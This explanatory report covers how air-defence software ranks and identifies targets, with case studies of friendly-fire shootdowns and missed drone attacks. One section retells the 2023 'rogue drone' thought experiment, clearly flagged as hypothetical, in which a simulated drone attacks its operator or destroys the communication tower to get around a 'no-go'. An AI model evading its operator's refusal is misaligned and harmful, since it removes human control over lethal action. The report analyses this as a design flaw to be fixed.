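Suppose an officer has marked jet C "do not attack" because the flight schedule has a jet due back at this time. The mark is separate from the probability that the software calculates.

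In the weighted design, the mark takes 0.2 off the score. The silent jet's score drops from 0.42 to 0.22, still above the drone's 0.12. A first shot at the jet is worth 0.15, more than the 0.12 for a second shot at the missile, so the base fires at an aircraft that an officer has marked as protected.

A penalty of 0.35 would cut the jet's score to 0.07 and put it last. But urgency rises as the jet approaches. After 40 seconds its score would be 0.70 without the penalty and 0.35 with it, well above the drone's 0.15. Only a penalty as large as the highest possible score would be safe in every case, and a penalty that large is effectively a rule.

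A more careful designer would assign a penalty to shooting down a friendly aircraft and multiply it by the probability that the aircraft is friendly. If the penalty is 2, firing at the jet has an expected benefit of 0.42 and an expected penalty of 0.30 × 2 = 0.60, so the base holds fire. This protects friendly aircraft when the software's estimate is uncertain, but much less when the estimate is wrong and close to certain. If two unanswered queries have wrongly raised the jet's probability of being hostile to 0.99, the expected penalty falls to 0.02 and the base fires.

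A rule removes the jet from the list whatever its score. Both interceptors then go to the missile, and the result stays the same even if the jet gets closer, stays silent or turns towards the base.

A firm rule can protect an attacker if the mark is wrong. Nothing the track does will put it back on the threat list until somebody removes the mark, whereas under a weighted design strong enough evidence would eventually outweigh it. The choice depends on whether the marks or the scores are more often wrong, and on which error would do more damage. Authority matters too, because rules of engagement and no-strike lists are orders. A weight lets the software override an order whenever the score is high enough, while a rule leaves that decision to whoever has the authority to change the mark.

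A rule stops a high score from overriding a label, but the label can still be wrong. Suppose no officer has marked the jet, and the base's rule protects every track whose identity is "friend". When the reply drops out, the software changes the identity to "unknown". The rule no longer applies, the jet's score is 0.42, and the second interceptor goes to it, just as it would if the base had no rule.

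The rule can instead allow fire only at tracks with positive evidence of being hostile, as "weapons tight" does. Breaking Defense (2020) quotes a speaker on Mode 5 who said that crews need "a 'lack of friendly' and a 'positive hostile'" before they engage. Jet C's silence is only a "lack of friendly", so under this rule the base would hold fire whatever failure rate the designers had assumed.

*Who Goes There* explains why forces don't always follow such a rule. Fighters defending a large area can assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly, because other defences behind them will get another chance at it. An aircraft carrier's escorts have strict orders because a single attacker that gets through can disable the carrier. The base in the example is more like the carrier than the large area, so its designers might resist the safer rule.

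### The "rogue drone" thought experiment

The best-known story about a weapon with a badly chosen penalty describes a test that never took place. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone sent to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person giving the final go-ahead. As PolitiFact retells it, training had reinforced that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so the drone attacked the operator when given a "no-go". Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton on how the trainers then taught the drone not to do this: "You're gonna lose points if you do that". In his account, the drone then destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

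The story spread online as an account of a real simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the society added a notice saying Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had described a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Vice quotes Hamilton as saying "We've never run that experiment", though he still considered the outcome plausible.

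The story describes a real kind of design fault, though it is not evidence of how any drone has behaved. The imagined drone can attack after a "no-go" because the operator's refusal does not lock the weapon. The penalty covers only killing the operator, so the drone can block the refusal in other ways without penalty. A rule against attacking the operator would have the same gap, because it would not cover the tower.

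Designers could close the gap without listing everything the drone must not attack. They could keep the weapon locked until a "yes" arrives, so that destroying the tower would also end the attack. They could also give no points in training for hitting a site the operator had refused, so that the drone would gain nothing by silencing anyone.

### Masks and constraints

A program that learns by trial and error can have a rule built into how it chooses targets. It typically gives each possible target a probability and then picks one. An action mask sets the probability of every barred target to zero before the choice, so the program cannot pick one, whatever its score. In Palmas's drone-swarm simulation, the trained program masks drones that are already out of action, while the hand-written method it is compared with adds 1,000 to their distance score, which is a weight.

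Masking also means the program gets no feedback on the choices it can't make, so it never learns to avoid them. If a friendly drone later appears without a mark, nothing in the training would steer the program away from it.

Assignment software can apply the same rule as a constraint. The computer still minimises the total surviving threat, but it considers only assignments that fire nothing at a protected track. In the earlier example of a base with six interceptors, the sixth would then go to the missile instead of the friendly jet.

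A constraint can also apply to a probability. The base could refuse to fire at anything with less than a 90 per cent chance of being hostile. It could then still fire at the missile (95 per cent) and the drone (90 per cent), but not at the silent jet (70 per cent). Raising the minimum to 95 per cent would protect more friendly aircraft, but the base could no longer fire at the drone. And if the software has wrongly raised the jet's probability to 99 per cent after two silent queries, the base could fire at the jet under either minimum.

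Constraints can conflict. Suppose one requires a 99 per cent chance of stopping a missile, and another forbids firing through a corridor that friendly aircraft are using. If the only way to reach 99 per cent is to fire through the corridor, no assignment satisfies both. Designers have to decide beforehand which constraint to relax, or have the software stop and alert the crew. Some solving methods replace a constraint with a large penalty when they can't find a solution, which quietly turns the rule back into a weight.

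### Slowing the change down

Software can require, for example, three unanswered queries in a row, or 20 seconds without a reply, before it changes a track's label from "friend" to anything else. This filters out brief interruptions, such as a wing blocking the antenna during a turn. If each query had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of going unanswered by accident, three in a row would go unanswered about once in 80,000 tries. Waiting doesn't filter out a dead transponder, but it gives other evidence time to arrive, such as a radio call or a turn towards the runway.

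The Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the British jet as its flight path changed. The Ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds.

In the example, the base can wait 73 seconds before it has to fire at the jet, if it needs to stop any attacker at least 5 km away and its interceptors fly at 900 metres a second. If its radar had first seen the jet at 8 km, it could wait only 7 seconds. A fixed delay that is harmless in the first case could use up all the available time in the second, so it makes more sense to set the delay by the latest safe moment to fire.

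Delays also help real attackers. A missile that the software had wrongly labelled as friendly would fly 6 km during a 20-second wait. Designers can limit the damage by delaying only changes away from "friend", so that a valid IFF reply changes a label to "friend" at once. They can also set separate limits for gaining and losing a label. If a track becomes "hostile" above 90 per cent and stops being hostile only below 60 per cent, small errors won't switch its label back and forth.

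The last Mode 5 query before a launch can catch an outdated label. It draws a reply even from a transponder on standby, but not from one that has lost power. DOT&E found in 2014 that both Patriot and Aegis needed to improve their use of this query.

### Handing the decision to a person

When the software can't settle on a label, it can refer the decision to a person. A classifier's own confidence score is a poor trigger for this, since a network with no "unknown" option may give a wrong label a high score. Shaya suggests a simpler trigger for radar images that doesn't require a better network. The system can compare the angle from which it took the image with the angles in its library, and send the image to an analyst whenever the gap is large for a possible vehicle type.

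*Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) gives another trigger. In its example, several sources leave a track with four possible identities: friend, neutral, hostile and unknown. Each has a probability above a set threshold, so the system shows the operator all four instead of picking the most probable.

For jet C, the change in classification is the most useful trigger for an alert. A track that follows the flight schedule and has sent valid replies but then goes silent is unusual enough to check, whatever its new score. The alert should include the old label, the reason for the change and the time left to decide. An operator who sees only "unknown, ranked second" isn't told that the base was expecting this jet.

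Someone also has to decide what the weapon does if nobody answers. Holding fire protects the jet but leaves the base exposed if the jet is an attacker. A force could set different defaults for different tracks, such as holding fire on one that has sent a valid reply in the past few minutes and letting the weapon fire at one that never has.

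## Why have air defences fired on friendly and civilian aircraft?

Official inquiries have reconstructed five shootdowns between 1988 and 2024 in enough detail to show what went wrong. In four of them, a computer or its crew had classified an aircraft as an incoming missile. In the fifth, the crew mistook an airliner for an enemy fighter. Mistaking an aircraft for a missile is especially dangerous because crews assume that an incoming missile is hostile and don't expect it to answer an IFF query, whereas they still have to work out whose side a jet is on.

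### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, an Airbus A300, and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system detected the Airbus almost at once, and the crew marked it as an assumed enemy, partly because of where it had come from. The airliner's transponder answered with a civil code, but an operator then reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's recordings contain no military code from the airliner. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that the operator had left his IFF equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had flown on,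 and had picked up a military aircraft there.

After that report, people in the ship's combat centre referred to the aircraft as an F-14. One of them checked the airline timetable but failed to match the track to flight 655, which had left late. Others called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might, but the recordings show it climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet at about 380 knots.

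The ship broadcast several warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. The warnings on the civil emergency frequency did not name the flight, so its pilots may not have realised they were the ones in danger. The captain, Will Rogers, had told his superiors he would fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. He waited until it was about half that distance away before authorising the shot.

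The inquiry attributed the false reports of a descent mainly to stress. Once the crew expected an F-14 attack, some of them unconsciously made the data fit that expectation, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". The reused track number is another possible explanation. The software had replaced the airliner's original number, 4474, with 4131, and 4474 was later assigned to a different aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have read a falling altitude. This could explain some of the reports of a descent, but not the F-14 label, which came from the IFF reading.

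Fogarty's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. The inquiry did criticise the large screens for not showing altitude, which operators had to read on a small screen and work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling. The nearby frigate USS Sides was also tracking the airliner. Her captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged it no threat.

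The inquiry did not blame the threat ranking. Once the crew had misidentified the aircraft as an F-14, even a perfect ranking formula would have made no difference, because any sensible formula would rank an F-14 descending towards the ship at that distance near the top.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war had the task of stopping ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no general air defence role, so a battery had little reason to fire at an aircraft unless its software mistook the aircraft for a missile, which happened twice.

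On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it descended, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The jet did not answer an IFF query, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both aviators.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found that the Tornado's crew had followed the set speeds and heights for an approach to the base. That approach happened to meet the Patriot's broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. According to the inquiry, the jet might have flown a different route if planners had allowed for the positions of the batteries.

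The battery also had very little information to help it correct the error. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link to its battalion headquarters and could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The inquiry thought the missing link had probably also kept the crew from loading the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. This left the encrypted Mode 4 as the only automatic check, and the jet's transponder had probably lost power.

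The inquiry concluded that the lack of Mode 1 codes made a wrong identification more likely. But if the whole transponder had lost power, it would not have answered in Mode 1 either. A working link to headquarters would probably have helped more, because people or radars elsewhere might have recognised two Tornados on their way home. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence even without this link.

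McCarthy's MIT thesis uses a method that looks for missing safeguards at every level of an organisation, instead of a single chain of mistakes. The method suits this accident because most of the people involved had followed their instructions. The inquiry found no fault with the soldiers. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not covered false alarms.

The other Patriot shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. The software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Less about this case is public because the reports of the official boards of inquiry are classified. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battalion ordered a battery to ready its launchers after a ballistic missile track appeared. By his account, the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers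 were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

In the third friendly-fire incident that the Defense Science Board counted, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy missile site.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, according to Hawley. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two killed friendly aircrew, so 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so Patriot units shot down about one flight in 20,000. There were so many more friendly flights than enemy missiles that if the batteries had fired at just one friendly flight in 4,500, they would have shot at as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

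Automation is part of the official explanation for the Patriot accidents. The Defense Science Board described the system's operation as "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley's team, which studied the accidents for the Army, traced them to what it called "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated one function after another and left operators with the rest, without establishing what that was or whether people could do it.

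Hawley adds that the operators had mostly done what the Army trained them to do. The general who commissioned the study complained of their "absolute trust in automation", but the wrong label came from software known to misclassify tracks. Blaming only the crew or only the computer therefore misses much of the cause.

### Flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences waited for an American response. The authorities left civil airspace open. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran a few hours later. Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at it from a Tor, a short-range missile launcher, and killed all 176 people on board.

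Iran admitted the shootdown three days later. Its investigators said the crew had moved the launcher and not realigned it with north, which made every direction on its display wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner south-east of the launcher and flying north-west would appear to be west-south-west of it and flying east-north-east. A normal departure from Tehran could therefore look like something approaching the city from the west.

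The operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. According to the Iranian investigators, he tried to report the target to his command post, but the message did not get through. His orders required permission to fire, but he fired without it. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

A misaligned launcher only partly explains the error. Misalignment rotates the radar picture, which changes an object's apparent compass bearing and course but not its distance, speed or height. The display should still have shown an object climbing through several thousand feet, as airliners do after take-off but cruise missiles near their target generally do not. Other airliners would also have appeared in the wrong places, so comparing the picture with another radar's could have revealed the fault.

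Other governments have not accepted Iran's account as complete. A Canadian forensic team reported in 2021 that it found no evidence of a planned attack, but it held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the conditions that led to the shootdown, including the open airspace. The same year, an Ontario court ruled that the shootdown was intentional, in a case Iran did not defend. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023.

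If the Iranian account is right, this accident differs from the others because the sensor reported the airliner's direction wrongly from the start, and nothing on the operator's screen marked the data as doubtful. Better ranking or classification software would have received the same false direction.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024 local time (about 23:25 UTC on 21 December), the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles in the Red Sea at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew had ejected, and the other just missed the second. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out.

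The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Truman's group but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut their ten-day joint exercise to two days.

On the night of the accident, the group made its first strike on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Gettysburg took no part in the planning. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, writes in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that the ship's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the fighters that would defend the group. Officers on the carrier controlled those fighters, while the Gettysburg controlled the missile defence, so neither team could easily see what the other was doing.

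The Houthis responded sooner than the crew had expected. The US strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. To meet the attack, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Marine Corps Times reports.

The crew had several ways to recognise a friendly jet, and most of them were working badly:

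| Source of identification | Condition before the shootdown |
|---|---|
| Mode 5 IFF | An average of 11 faults a day in the week before, and five failures and resets in the last five hours |
| Link 16, the data link that reports friendly positions | Frequent dropouts, and an outage of about three hours earlier that evening |
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter was landing |
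| An E-2D radar aircraft overhead | A radar fault |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships | Known problems since the start of the deployment |

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on IFF faults that included out-of-date replies, missing Mode 5 replies and replies that the software did not match with the shared radar picture. Shukla adds that the crew did not report the five failures that evening to the group, although its standing orders required every ship to have working IFF.

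The watch in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were flying back. The new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). People on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two Super Hornets appeared on their screens as "unknown". The crew concluded that the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles.

A crew that does not know about a fault in its ship's equipment can mistake a weak cue for strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile. In the earlier example of jet C, a crew that expects friendly transponders to fail 2.3 per cent of the time should raise the probability that a silent jet is hostile from 5 to 70 per cent. If the crew knew that its own equipment was missing half of all friendly replies, it should raise the probability only to about 10 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate the effect.

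Other evidence suggested that the aircraft were friendly. Shukla puts the first jet at about 2,000 feet, flying at 300 knots. It had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five nautical miles behind, at about 5,000 feet. Both were slower than a typical cruise missile and much higher than one making a final run at a ship. According to the Washington Times, the investigation cited "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly.

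According to Shukla's timeline, the ship's crew detected the two tracks at 23:23 UTC and announced the first engagement a minute later. The crew of the first jet saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone or cruise missile, until it turned towards them. The ship fired at the second jet about 40 seconds after the first shot. The second pilot switched on his afterburners and was ready to eject when he saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

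The launches also endangered a helicopter. According to Shukla, its crew was approaching the Gettysburg with night-vision goggles and had no warning of the engagement, and the glare of the first launch left them unable to see through the goggles.

Senior officers on the carrier had the authority to stop the ship from firing. The group used "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. Marine Corps Times reports that the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the displays had labelled a missile, and that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The officer on watch for the group still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

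The investigation concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The order would have had to arrive within about 40 seconds of the first launch. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose equipment is working, and that the known IFF and data-link faults called for tighter control.

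#### What the inquiry blamed

The investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group, but does not mention equipment.

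The Aviationist went further and reported that no mechanical failures contributed. This conflicts with passages TWZ quotes from the investigation, in which the investigators list the faulty IFF, radar-sharing network and friendly-position messages among the circumstances of the decision to fire. They seem to argue that the captain could have known about these faults and allowed for them. He was responsible for firing on weak evidence, but the evidence was weak largely because of the faults.

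Before the Navy published its findings, Kevin Eyer wrote in Station HYPO, citing unnamed sources, that at least one operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet that the ship later shot down. The published summaries do not mention this. After that reply, the ship switched off part of its radar so that the helicopter could land. When the radar detected the jet again, the crew labelled it a hostile missile. If this is right, the ship lost the jet's correct identity when it lost the track. Software that stores earlier replies would have helped only if it also linked the new track to the old one.

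Eyer also reported that another operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to say so, but the message got stuck in the ship's computer. He argued that a spoken warning to the captain might have prevented the shot. The Navy criticised the lack of forceful backup, which is consistent with Eyer's account but doesn't confirm it.

The captain, Justin Hodges, handed over command on 30 January 2025 at the end of his tour, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). Some reports say the Navy "relieved" him, a word also used for routine handovers. The Navy says it took action against those responsible but has not disclosed what it did or to whom.

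### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

Two cases from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran show why it is risky to assume a computer was at fault. In March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* cites sources who call this Kuwaiti friendly fire. One of the pilots ejected, returned to flying and was shot down again over Iran about a month later.

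In early commentary, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discussed the Patriot's programming and noted that it was unclear why a system built to stop ballistic missiles would mistake an F-15 for one. Press reports have since said that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired at the jets. If so, a Patriot battery's classification software played no part in the shooting. No official inquiry appears to have published findings that blame automation.

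The other case happened on 4 December, when an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman after Iran launched drones and missiles towards shipping and US forces. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. In a preliminary assessment, US Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It is not clear whether anything hit the F-16, and the full investigation is still open.

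Neither account describes what the attacking pilot's displays showed. Fighters also carry radar and IFF equipment, which could have produced a wrong label, but the pilot could also have misread a correct display or mistaken a jet for an enemy by sight. These cases show that friendly fire remains a danger when a pilot, rather than a ground battery or a ship, chooses the target.

### What recurs

The five older cases involved quite different weapons, but the crews' situations were similar. In nearly every case, an attack had just taken place or seemed imminent. The Vincennes was already in a gun battle, the Tor operator was waiting for American missiles, and the Gettysburg had spent hours under attack. The Patriot crews were watching for ballistic missiles. Each crew therefore had reason to expect the kind of target it thought it saw.

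Someone outside the firing crew usually knew that the aircraft was friendly or civilian. Air traffic controllers had cleared both airliners to take off. The Tornado's home base was expecting it, and the carrier's controllers were already talking to the first Super Hornet. This information either did not reach the firing crew or reached them in a form they could miss, so more sensors alone would not have solved the problem.

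The Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the battery that hit the Tornado all fired on grounds of self-defence. Weapons control status gives little protection in such cases, because a crew may defend itself even under "weapons hold". Requiring positive evidence that a track is hostile doesn't help much either if a friendly aircraft is labelled "incoming missile" and the crew accepts the label as that evidence.

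Investigators have a harder time establishing how much each factor contributed, because inquiries study nights when something went wrong, and many of the same conditions exist on other nights. At 11 IFF faults a day, the Gettysburg had about 77 in the week before the shootdown, and it did not shoot down a friendly aircraft after any of the earlier ones. Investigators would need records from ordinary nights to know whether the watch change or the radar gap made the difference. The Defense Science Board likewise acknowledged that it often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

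The inquiries and forces responded mainly to the faults that each accident had exposed:

| Accident | Changes and recommendations | Problem they address |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Fogarty's inquiry recommended better display of altitude, and the Navy funded research on decisions under stress | Operators reported a climbing aircraft as descending |
| Tornado | The British inquiry recommended research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of Strike Command added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure | The crew did not know their transponder had failed, and planners had not allowed for the positions of the batteries |
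| Both Patriot shootdowns | The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to Mode 4 and safe return corridors, and the Army developed new Patriot software | Crews trusted automatic classifications and had little other information |
| Flight 752 | Iran tried members of its armed forces, and Canada began an international campaign to keep airliners out of conflict zones | The launcher crew fired without permission, and airspace stayed open |
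| Gettysburg | The Navy spent more than $55 million on Aegis faults and began 15 training initiatives | Software lost or delayed identifications, and crews had trained together too little |

The Navy found that the Gettysburg's IFF software problem also affected ships other than cruisers, so the repairs may protect aircraft from many other ships. Shukla says the group also restricted its flying and tightened its missile defence procedures in the short term, which reduced both the chance of another mistake and the group's ability to fight.

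Some remedies took a long time or never arrived as planned. In 2005 the Defense Science Board expected Patriot to merge by about 2015 into MEADS, a new American, German and Italian system with better links to other radars. The United States later decided not to buy MEADS. The armed forces replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5. By December 2024 both the Gettysburg and the Super Hornets carried Mode 5 equipment, but the ship's crew still saw the two jets as "unknown".

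## When has a real attacker been ranked too low?

Some crews have made the opposite mistake and held their fire at an aircraft or drone that went on to hit them or the people they were defending. A bad ranking is only one possible reason. If no sensor detected the attacker, there was no track to rank, and if the crew fired and the interceptor failed, the ranking had done its job. In a ranking failure, the defenders had a track but gave it the wrong label, or labelled it correctly and still treated it as less urgent than it was. Military inquiries have published findings on these eight attacks:

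| Attack | What happened to the attacker's track | Ranking failure? |
|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, May 1987 | The crew knew it was an Iraqi fighter and expected it to fly past | Yes |
| Tower 22, Jordan, January 2024 | Radar showed an unknown object, and nobody assessed it | Yes |
| Tel Aviv, July 2024 | Operators classified the drone as harmless | Yes |
| Binyamina, Israel, October 2024 | Operators lost a hostile drone and presumed it had crashed | Yes |
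| Yavne, Israel, December 2024 | Operators found the drone suspicious but thought it might be civilian | Yes |
| Ben Gurion Airport, Israel, May 2025 | The defenders fired at the missile, but the interceptor malfunctioned | No |
| Ramon Airport, Israel, September 2025 | Operators did not classify the drone as hostile | Yes |
| Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, March 2026 | No sensor detected the drone | No |

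The Israeli findings come mostly from initial inquiries that the air force carried out into its own performance.

### USS Stark, 1987

An Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles as the ship patrolled the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. The U.S. Navy (2018) released the findings of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation but blacked out his opinions. The crew had correctly identified the aircraft long before the attack. The destroyer USS Coontz, passing on data from an American radar aircraft, repeatedly reported the fighter, track 2202, as an Iraqi aircraft flying a "ship attack profile". About 50 minutes before the missiles hit, the Stark's captain told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defence in his absence, to watch it closely.

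The last minutes went as follows:

- 21:02: an operator told the officer that the jet would pass 4 nautical miles from the ship. The watch had assumed it would come no closer than 11.
- 21:03: with the jet 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked to send a radio warning. The officer answered, "No, wait."
- 21:05: the jet turned towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody noticed.
- 21:07: the jet fired its first missile. The officer saw that it had turned.
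- 21:08: the jet fired again, and the crew sent their first warning.
- 21:09: both missiles hit.

An Exocet had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles, so a jet carrying one was still dangerous when passing 4 miles away. Closest point of approach is a useful cue for an aircraft that must fly over its target to bomb it, but a poor one for an aircraft with a long-range missile.

The officer knew the jet's capabilities but, with some reason, misjudged what its pilot would do. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraq had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months without attacking an American warship. Operators on the radar aircraft called these flights "strike support" instead of "hostile". But the same missions had struck 40 ships, about one for every eight flights, and there was a risk that a pilot would fire without checking which ship he had found. The Stark's officers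 had heard in a briefing that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

Software played little part in the mistake. The automatic tracker for the air-search radar was out of order, so sailors tracked the jet manually, and nobody staffed the weapons control position until the attack had begun. The operator of the equipment that detects enemy radars had silenced its missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him.

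Press accounts at the time said the crew switched the Phalanx gun to automatic as the first missile hit, but Sharp found that it stayed in stand-by mode throughout. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes his conclusion that the ship's weapons, "if properly employed", could have defended it without it taking the first hit. It is less certain that the gun itself would have stopped the missiles, because they came in near the edge of the arc it could cover and the crew never turned the ship to give it a clear shot.

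Three days earlier, the crew of the Coontz had radioed another Iraqi Mirage at 39 miles, turned their ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed their decoys. That jet never turned towards them, so nobody knows whether the precautions made any difference.

### Tower 22, 2024

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. The explanation has since changed twice. The next day, officials told AP that US forces might have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to the base. The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* gave the same account. About a week later, The Intercept (2024) reported a preliminary military finding that the base had never detected the drone, probably because it flew too low for the radar.

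The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, supports neither version. At 5:31 a.m. the screen in the operations centre showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew were following the American drone with their surveillance camera as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the unknown object, and four minutes later it exploded in the living quarters.

Soldiers told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens. They described two objects that they took to be birds or too far away to matter. If one of these was the drone, they mislabeled it; otherwise, they never labeled it at all. It is hard for outsiders to tell which happened because the Army withheld more than half of the report. The base's radars did not classify objects as drones, so no software would have raised the drone's priority.

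A correct ranking might not have stopped the drone, because the base had only electronic jamming. Four months earlier the regional command had refused the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down. But four minutes was enough time to send people to the bunkers. The enlisted leader in charge that night had little authority to act, or believed so. The crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", according to the report.

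### Drones over Israel, 2024 and 2025

A drone launched from Yemen killed a civilian in Tel Aviv in July 2024. According to Lappin and Binnie, in *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*, the Israeli air force relies on operators, not automatic classification, to interpret radar data. The operators had the drone on their screens for a few minutes and judged it harmless. It came from the west, as most civilian flights do, but flew much lower than an airliner would. Another threat was approaching from the east at about the same time.

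On 13 October 2024 a drone from the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah killed four soldiers at a training base near Binyamina. According to the air force's initial findings, reported by Berman (2024) in *Hezbollah UAV that killed 4 dropped off radar, then briefly reappeared*, jets and helicopters chased the drone and fired at it twice. It then dropped off the radar, and the air force assumed it had crashed. It reappeared for a minute in the half-hour before the strike, but operators did not recognise it as a drone, so no sirens sounded. According to Israel Hayom's *IDF launches inquiry after deadly UAV drone flies under the radar* (2024), residents of Yokne'am reported seeing the drone several minutes before it hit, and the air force answered that "everything is in order".

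A drone that flies too low for radar disappears from the screen, just like one that has been shot down. The operators had classified this drone correctly while they could see it, but lost the classification when they lost the track. If they had kept an entry for a hostile drone at an unknown position, the one-minute contact would have been much more suspicious. The air force has since decided to assume that a lost drone is still flying until someone finds evidence of a crash. It expects more sirens and false alarms as a result. A drone flying at 50 metres a second, for example, could be anywhere within 90 km after half an hour.

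In the failure at Yavne that December, operators had marked a drone from Yemen as suspicious, and a helicopter and other defences were ready to intercept it. According to Israel National News, the operators held back because it might have been a civilian aircraft and they could not track it continuously. Sirens did not sound because nobody had classified the drone as hostile. The air force commander concluded that warnings should go out widely even when the classification is unclear.

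His conclusion makes sense because a false siren does far less harm than a false shot. In the earlier example of overlapping scores, a base could sound its sirens at a score of 40 and fire only at 50. It would warn of about 98 per cent of attackers without firing at any additional harmless tracks.

Nine months later, in September 2025, a drone from Yemen hit the passenger terminal at Ramon Airport and lightly injured eight people. Again, no sirens sounded and no interceptors were launched because the drone had not been labelled hostile. Ynet's *IDF: Houthi drone that hit Ramon Airport was not identified as 'hostile'* reports that the military had detected it and found no technical malfunction. Air defence troops had wrongly failed to classify it as a threat, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF intercepts 3 Houthi drones launched at south*. Israeli forces shot down three other drones near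 the Egyptian border at about the same time.

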